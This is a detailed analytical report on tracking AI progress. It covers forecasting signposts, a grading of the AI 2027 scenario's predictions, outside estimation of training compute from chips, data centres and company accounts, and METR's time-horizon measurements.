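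The report identifies three cruxes. The capability crux is whether present methods will lead to AGI if developers keep adding compute and data. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy, and the takeoff crux is how quickly AI would improve once it reached human level at key tasks. A table in the report links these questions to indicators in five domains: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in compute, and skills that matter to national security.

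This is a better starting point than a general list of impressive achievements, because each indicator is tied to a specific question. But the report's analysis shows how hard it will be to answer some of those questions. Both sides of the capability crux expect benchmark scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether models trained at a cost of $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike those in their training data, but the largest training runs when the report appeared cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

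The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is an obvious signpost for takeoff. Sarma and colleagues warn that a rising share need not mean that progress will accelerate, since developers may need more automation just to maintain their current pace. People who expect lasting bottlenecks and people who expect an intelligence explosion could therefore predict the same rise.

Diffusion may be even harder to track. Weak productivity figures would be consistent both with a future in which companies never integrate AI deeply and with the early years of a great transformation. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains because firms had to reorganise around it first. Sarma and colleagues accept that evidence may not gradually settle this question.

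The following table compares the three sets. The Government Office for Science names no indicators, so its entries are quantities that differ between its scenarios.

| Uncertainty | Possible signpost | Covered by | Class of source | Can the public read the value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can present methods produce general reasoning? | Scores on unfamiliar problems | Sarma and colleagues; Hobbs and colleagues | Outside testing | Yes, for released models |
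| Does more compute still buy more capability? | Cost of the largest training runs and the gains from them | Sarma and colleagues; Hobbs and colleagues | Physical traces, accounts, developers' statements | Sometimes for total spending, rarely for one run |
| Will AI speed up AI research? | Share of research tasks that AI performs | All three | Developers' statements | Only what companies publish |
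| How fast will AI change the economy? | Productivity and depth of adoption | Sarma and colleagues; Government Office for Science | Official statistics, trials | Yes, but late |
| Will AI replace workers? | Unemployment and entry-level hiring | Government Office for Science | Official statistics | Yes, but late |
| Will a few companies keep their lead? | Gap between open and closed models | Government Office for Science | Outside testing | Yes, for released models |
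| Can people control AI and prevent misuse? | Incidents and tests of dangerous skills | Sarma and colleagues; Government Office for Science | Government testing, incident reports | Partly |
| Will governments cooperate? | Shared standards and trade controls | Government Office for Science | Public record | Mostly |

The economic signposts are the easiest for the public to observe, but they track effects that may appear years after the capability that causes them. The signpost for the takeoff question could give the earliest warning, but companies hold nearly all the data for it. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and want companies to standardise their monitoring of it.

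They also rate signals by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They rate trends in compute and capital investment highly, and specific forecasts of when AGI will arrive poorly. The high rating for investment deserves some caution, because forecasts can influence what they predict. If investors spend more because experts have begun to expect AGI sooner, the forecasts and the spending are not independent signs.

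### Automatic tripwires or planned reviews

Some triggers only start a review, while a tripwire sets off a response that officials chose in advance. Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise against tripwires for AI. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people dispute their importance once a model has crossed them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The researchers would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments and give decision-makers a shared vocabulary.

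The same report nevertheless recommends concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, planners should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. This is consistent with the advice against tripwires as long as the trigger only starts a review.

There is a reasonable case for committing to more than that. Governments did little when models passed exams, but if they had made no commitments to act, this doesn't show that commitments fail. Officials who must debate each new result can always find a reason to wait, and a long debate may use up the time that the warning gave them.

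Sarma and colleagues make part of this case themselves, writing that security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building the means to test for it too early. They also note that developers' safety frameworks already contain triggers of this kind.

A workable compromise would be to commit in advance to steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as hiring more testers, and to decide on expensive or restrictive measures after a review. The RAND objections are much weaker against a modest budget increase than against a ban.

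Both of the report's examples need more detail before anyone can use them. The first trigger needs a success rate, because a model that finishes a three-week project half the time may be far from finishing it nine times out of ten. The second needs a definition of "substantially automate" and someone outside the companies who can see the figure.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

A signpost needs a current reading, and readings in AI go out of date quickly. In their report's table of indicators, Sarma and colleagues put the best models well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. An earlier chapter gives scores, as of 20 February 2026, of roughly 85 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At least the first score is hard to reconcile with the table. Language models drafted most of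 the report, and people then checked and revised it, so the mismatch may be an editing error or an outdated reading. Either way, a planner who consulted only the table would have been misinformed about model performance even on the day it was published.

Rates of change can also go out of date. Sarma and colleagues write that the length of research-like tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Government Office for Science, citing the evaluators at METR, puts the length for software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month rate, 4 minutes would have grown to about 40 minutes. The average since 2019 may be accurate for the whole period but still predict the next two years poorly.

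Official publications also add delays. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Hobbs and colleagues published their paper in February 2026 with evidence up to October 2025, and their starting scores described systems from late 2024.

One remedy is to update the list frequently. The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) monitors signals online against three projections of how fast AI will progress. AI tools find the news and draft the current readings, which human experts review. This makes frequent updates practical, but the institute warns that the tools may miss some developments and misinterpret others. Frequent updates may also encourage readers to react to noise.

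### Grading AI 2027

Scenarios that give dates for events are easier to test than scenarios that describe 2030 as a whole. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, for example, models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks, a shortage of data limits progress, and American investment stalls. Anthropic's purchase commitments alone show that investment has not stalled. This should make that version of the plateau less likely, though a plateau is still possible because investors can be wrong about a technology.

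The most thorough test so far concerns AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI models to speed up its own research. In 2027, the company automates all its coding and then builds superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in almost every field.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and accepted that specific hypotheses are less likely to be true than vague ones. Some wrong details were therefore to be expected. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, so it is more useful to compare the pace of events with the story than to check individual details.

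In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a pace of progress for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. OpenAI's valuation roughly illustrates the method. It was $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI didn't reach that level until October, about six months after publication. By this simple calculation, the pace was about a third.

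Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The predictions behind this figure differed in accuracy and difficulty. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. Some of the successful qualitative predictions were easy to get right. The scenario described developers training models to follow a written specification, which the graders admit developers were already doing when it was published. That prediction would have come true in almost any future, so its success is not evidence for the scenario.

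The overall figure also depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned compute, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Averaging by category makes sense if the compute predictions largely reflect the same trend.

The choice affects the resulting forecast. In AI 2027, the takeoff runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The graders also expect growth in compute and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

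This is a lot to conclude from nine months of evidence. The method assumes that one number can describe the pace of very different trends and that this number will stay the same for years. The scenario's most distinctive claim is that AI research will speed itself up in 2027, and many people who doubt that claim could have made similar predictions for 2025.

### What the graders could not settle

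A few items were hard to grade because the facts were private. The graders' best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They describe their uncertainty as extremely wide, because developers disclose too little about training compute for outsiders to rule out a bigger run.

The AI Futures Project had even more trouble with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. When the group wrote AI 2027, it had to guess how large uplift already was. It lowered its estimate for early 2025 after a METR trial found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. As a result, its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old one for the start of the year. The item scored only 17 per cent, according to a reply on Second Thoughts apparently written by one of the graders, who attributes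 the low score mostly to the revised starting point and not to slow growth since. In another reply, on the AI Futures Project blog, the group says it wishes it had better estimates.

Uplift is probably the most relevant item, since the story depends on it, but it also has the worst data. A forecast of uplift could have been right or badly wrong, and no one could have shown which.

Errors and vagueness in the forecasts caused other problems. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability grew at 1.04 times the forecast pace by one calculation and 0.66 times by another. Both calculations used the same measurements, but the group had originally published a graph with an error, so two curves could count as the forecast. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the graders put the real lead at no more than two months. A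 reader objected that the graders had not named the leading company, and that different companies now seemed to lead in different areas. If so, there is no single lead to compare with the forecast.

Another weakness is that the forecasters graded their own predictions. They published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check, and they reported that events had moved more slowly than in their scenario. But they chose the weights and the estimates for the private quantities themselves.

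A grade can change quickly too. The reply on Second Thoughts reports that, since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuation was roughly back on track. Investors later valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading, close to the $2.5 trillion the scenario gave its leading company for 2026. Anyone who took the October 2025 valuation as a sign of slow progress would have had to reverse that judgement within about a year.

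### Why the same result moves some people and not others

Other forecasters made a similar mixture of errors. Participants in a survey that the AI Futures Project cites expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. They also expected AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. Whether AI seemed to be progressing faster or slower than expected therefore depended on which of the two indicators one used.

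*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers what such misses should mean for longer forecasts. It reports that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later. Low scores should therefore count somewhat against the early dates. But forecasters as a whole should not change their minds much, because some who expect a long wait agree that scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure progress towards human-level machines. This is a crucial difference, for example, between Lifland and the AI start-up Mechanize.

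Suppose two forecasters both give AGI by 2030 a probability of 20 per cent. Both think a certain record benchmark score has an 80 per cent chance of being achieved next year if AGI is coming by 2030. If it isn't, the first gives the score a 30 per cent chance, and the second, who thinks benchmarks are poor evidence, gives it 70 per cent. If the score is achieved, the first should raise the probability of AGI by 2030 to 40 per cent, and the second only to about 22 per cent. Both saw the same result and calculated correctly, but their forecasts now differ because they disagreed about how likely the score was without AGI by 2030.

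Before spending money on tracking a signpost, planners can check whether it would change anyone's mind. They can ask people with opposing views what they would believe after each possible result, and drop the questions that would hardly move anyone. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend conditional forecasts, though mainly to show how a policy decision would change the outlook. People can only predict how their beliefs would change, and they may turn out to be more stubborn, or more easily impressed, than they expected.

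For 2026, the AI Futures Project chose to follow company revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, newer benchmarks, and studies of uplift. It expected to learn a lot from them, but guessed that by the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

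## Estimating training runs from outside

The graders of AI 2027 could not tell whether any company had trained a model with more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers rarely publish how many FLOP a training run used. Outsiders can estimate this number from the hardware the developer used, or from the size of the model and its training data. The calculations are short, and nearly all the error comes from the inputs.

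### Two formulas and a fallback

An estimator who knows something about the hardware can use

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for one another or for repairs. Nvidia's H100, the chip against which analysts usually measure others, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them run at 35 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

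100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Someone with a correct chip count would still have to guess the utilisation and the length of the run. This table gives the estimated training compute for plausible values of each, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 35% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 45% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

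The highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, but the true value would be at either extreme only if the estimator had misjudged both inputs in the same direction. If each input's range has an 80 per cent chance of containing its true value, and the errors are independent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the true total is between about 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26.

Estimators usually get such ranges by simulation, drawing random values for each input many times. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made 50,000 draws to estimate what several companies spent on training. In each draw they used the same utilisation and chip price for every model, because both depend largely on the state of the market. Drawing them separately for each model would have let a high guess for one model cancel a low guess for another, making the total look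 more certain than it was.

The number format matters as much as the length of the run. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so at the same utilisation the cluster above would perform 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for studying data centres assumes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. It also warns that Nvidia's data sheets normally quote twice this 8-bit speed, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros. Using that figure for a 16-bit run would overestimate its compute fourfold.

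Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35 per cent utilisation, those ranges imply 1.1 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch wanted the cost, so it skipped the FLOP count and multiplied chips by hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The hypothetical run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP takes 216 million chip-hours, which would cost about $430 million at $2 each. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) starts from the hardware's purchase price instead of rent, and also accounts for energy and research staff.

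An estimator who knows more about the model than about the chips can use a different formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total.

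This formula can give badly wrong results when the inputs are guesses. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov revises his estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because he ties the number of tokens to the number of parameters, his compute estimate depends on the square of the parameter count, so lowering that count by less than a third roughly halved the estimate. Halving the tokens per parameter brought the total reduction to about a factor of four.

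When estimators have neither set of numbers, they can estimate compute from benchmark scores. They look at models whose developers have published enough to calculate the compute, see how it relates to the scores, and use that relationship to estimate what a model with the new scores probably needed. This is the weakest of the three methods because it assumes that the developer was about as efficient as the others, which may be what an outsider wants to find out. Researchers also can't use a figure obtained this way as evidence that compute predicts capability.

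### Reading a data centre from above

The hardware formula requires the number of chips, and large numbers of chips need large buildings with a lot of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the servers and the network add 74 per cent, as Epoch AI assumes for some types of server, 100,000 H100s need about 120 megawatts. By November 2026, Epoch was tracking 96 AI data centres with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimates that these hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

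Satellite images show when builders clear the land, add the roofs and finish construction. Free images are frequent but too coarse for counting the fans on a cooling unit, which requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so early images can give more than a year's warning of new capacity. Old measurements also go out of date quickly, because the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

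Images of a building don't show whose models it is running. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), an entry on a large site in Nebraska, names Google as the owner of the chips but marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. It is even harder to tell which sites OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent much of their compute and often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret.

Cooling equipment gives a measure of power, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch uses the type of unit and features such as the number and width of its fans to estimate how much heat each can remove, and then calculates

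IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

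Epoch learned the true cooling capacity in two cases like this one, and its estimates were almost exact in both. Where it had only another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That is impressive accuracy for a method based on counting fans. However, Epoch adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs. For example, Epoch first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the model doesn't work on them.

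Epoch estimates the number of chips in a data center by dividing the center's power by the amount that one chip and its share of the other equipment use. It usually has to infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, and the type greatly affects how much computing capacity a given amount of power supports. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the most IT power in Epoch's data, at 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts but more computing capacity, equal to 1.1 million H100s compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

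All of these figures describe a site's capacity, but data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their maximum power because of idle time and maintenance. Chips give off heat whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, so even a perfect measurement of power use would not distinguish between the two.

Permit applications and grid requests give early evidence of a data centre's planned power. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application lists their number and capacity. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to its planned power. But some install far less, which is increasingly common at the largest sites, and plans can change after the permit is issued. Local governments also differ in what they put online. MISO, which operates the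 grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centres, but a developer can still shrink, delay or abandon a project after requesting a grid connection.

Epoch therefore compares sources where it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of the power each building needed, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

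The firm SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, while Epoch publishes its method. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt, but SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right because they can examine only Epoch's reasoning.

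### Chips, capital spending and contracts

Chip shipments measure how much hardware has left the factories. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch's database of chip sales put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Manufacturers often keep exact sales private, so Epoch works from financial reports and analysts' estimates. The figures arrive after each quarter ends, and Epoch assumes another quarter passes before the chips are running. That delay is long because new capacity doubles every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

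Shipments are a better guide to the computing capacity of countries than of companies. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the capacity shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Smuggling distorts such figures. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. For some companies, including xAI, Epoch's chip figures come from its own study of their data centres, so the two databases are not independent and their agreement confirms little.

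Capital spending measures what companies pay to build capacity. Epoch's rule of thumb is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. By this rule, a company that spent $19 billion would add about half a gigawatt. The rule doesn't account for differences in chip prices, local wages and taxes. Companies report total capital spending each quarter, but they may spend money on a building long before its chips arrive, and they may use those chips for advertising or cloud customers instead of a frontier model.

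An outsider can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, Epoch lists the Omaha site at 237 megawatts and $9.0 billion, but it calculated the dollar figure by multiplying the megawatts by its standard cost per megawatt.

Spending also depends on lenders. In June 2026 Epoch calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, a fall in spending could mean that credit had become scarce rather than that the companies had lost faith in larger models. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

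Cloud contracts are the only one of these traces that usually names the AI developer. They can also be signed years before the developer uses the compute. Anthropic's planned spending on cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations was $518 billion, compared with the $7.33 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in 2025 (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026). The price per chip is usually missing, so any estimate of the number of chips depends on an assumed price. For example, the $1.25 billion a month that Augment found in SpaceX's filing would rent about 1.1 million H100s at $1.50 an hour each, 860,000 at $2, or 570,000 at $3.

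Anthropic's accounts show that a developer's bill can cover far more computation than a single training run uses. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 per cent utilisation, $7.33 billion would pay for about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 46 runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most of the company's 2026 models did not reach that size. The estimate is crude because the bill covers more than chips and the company was also serving customers, but no plausible correction would reduce the total to the size of one run.

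### How OpenAI divided its compute

Outsiders need to know how a company divides its compute between experiments, final training runs and customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this division as one of the more feasible things for third parties to estimate from public sources. Epoch has estimated OpenAI's division for 2024.

According to investor documents seen by journalists, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running models for users and $1 billion on "research compute amortization" over "multiple years". The last item is an annual instalment of a larger cost. Epoch assumed two years of instalments, or $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training compute to get $5 billion for research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025, such as GPT-4.5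 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million in total.

On these figures, final training runs took roughly 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending, serving users 26 per cent, and experiments and other research about two-thirds. The last category includes small trial runs, generating artificial data, and training models OpenAI never released. The final runs' share of research spending does not depend much on the assumption about instalments. It is about 10 per cent if the instalments run over two years, 7 per cent if they run over four, and 12 per cent if the whole cost was $1 billion.

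The split of spending between research and serving users is less certain. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the final quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If that spending should be counted, the share that went to serving users was higher.

To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs came to 22.6 per cent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others, which would make final runs a larger share of their compute. Only MiniMax's share fits that idea, and it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training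 cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of failed jobs and pauses between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Reinforcement learning also has low utilisation, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts to be scored. Denain and Wu put this utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and at 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Outsiders evidently know little about this number, which matters more as reinforcement learning grows.

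Experiments have cost far more than final runs at all three companies, so a new data centre doesn't necessarily mean a larger model. A company could double its compute and use it to run more experiments. Denain and Wu hoped that Anthropic's share sale would provide another case, but the company's prospectus doesn't separate training from the rest of its research.

### Whether more compute means a better model

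Forecasters and regulators care about training compute mainly because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Developers also know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or released. Belfield (2024) adds in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a handful of companies can afford large runs, so a rule based on compute exempts everyone else. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues thought training compute was the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes.

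Before GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model than for the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch attributes this to researchers having learned to get far more out of post-training. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same level. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.

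GPT-5 was part of a pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold each year. Some of the largest runs did not produce the best models. Someone who tracked only the largest runs would have overestimated how quickly leading developers were scaling up, and could have missed where their progress was coming from.

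Figures that the companies published late in 2026 make the effect of post-training easier to see. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the pre-training loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, then compared these losses with scores on a general capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these values:

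| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without changing the loss. He found a similar pattern in three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Anthropic calculated these scores with its own version of the index, but only a very large error would reverse the order of GPT-4.5 and o3.

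The fallback method of inferring pre-training compute from capability also works poorly for the same models. It would imply that o3 had much more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, but the losses suggest that o3 had no more than GPT-4o.

OpenAI had published the losses to propose them as a shared measure of progress. Loss captures improvements in efficiency, which a FLOP count misses. But like pre-training compute, it doesn't reflect post-training, and companies measure it on different data. OpenAI uses its internal code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the graph that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, and that pre-training began to improve quickly again in 2026. OpenAI attributes the recent improvement mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. This would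 fit Epoch's forecast that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because better methods could also lower the loss.

Reasoning models also use more compute at run time, when they work through a problem before answering, and training FLOP don't include this. Outsiders can still estimate how much hardware is available for it, but peak speed is a poor guide because a chip that serves long conversations also needs a lot of fast memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Epoch index that accounts for this. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's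 GB300 chips achieved about half the calculated throughput.

Training compute is also becoming harder to define. If a large model generates training data for a small one, the small model's total could include the large model's training, only the compute used to generate the data, or neither. Two estimates could therefore differ many times over even if the estimators agree on all the facts.

Published figures for the closed models of 2026 remain scarce. Anthropic disclosed that "most" of the models it released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Nesov thinks that its largest, Mythos and Fable, used more, and puts Fable 5 at perhaps 3 × 10^26. Anthropic's partial disclosure is still informative, because several governments had planned closer scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP, and some of the models below that level had advanced the frontier when they came out.

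### Whether a large run could go unnoticed

Belfield argues that frontier training is hard to hide because it depends on huge, expensive and visible infrastructure. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, while the goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons each have between six and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if compute stopped driving progress or if algorithms became much more efficient.

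For the largest data centres he is probably right. Epoch can follow the construction of a gigawatt site from the time the land is cleared, and it has done so outside the United States as well. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But Epoch says that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and on the assumptions of the worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 37,000 H100s and 45 megawatts.

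A run inside a known data centre is even harder to notice, because nothing visible from outside distinguishes it from other work. The best constraint used to be the strain a large run would put on the company. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have had to tie up around half of them for three months to train a model with 10^27 FLOP. He says this would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for its users and experiments. That constraint has since loosened, as the same run in 16-bit arithmetic at 35 per cent utilisation would need about 370,000 H100s for 90 days, a third of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

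Outsiders can therefore rule out runs that exceed a company's capacity, but a run well below that limit can go unnoticed until the developer announces it. How much this matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. On LessWrong, backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since it suggests that frontier models need less than their designers had assumed. Nesov replied that the most dangerous capabilities may still require larger runs. He guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, in which case a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP. Another threefold gain would cut that to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the run would need only about 15 megawatts.

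## Measuring capabilities when the strongest models are unreleased

If the size of a training run is a poor guide to what a model can do, outsiders need to test the model itself, which most can do only after release. Two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, summarize such tests as a single number for each model. Forecasters rely on both to judge how fast AI is improving, so their judgments depend on how METR and Epoch AI produce these numbers and which models they leave out.

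### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A model's 50 per cent horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

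METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
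3. It connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and keeps it working from one step to the next, and adjusts the scaffold on a few practice tasks.
4. It runs the model six times on each test task, about 1,000 runs in all, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
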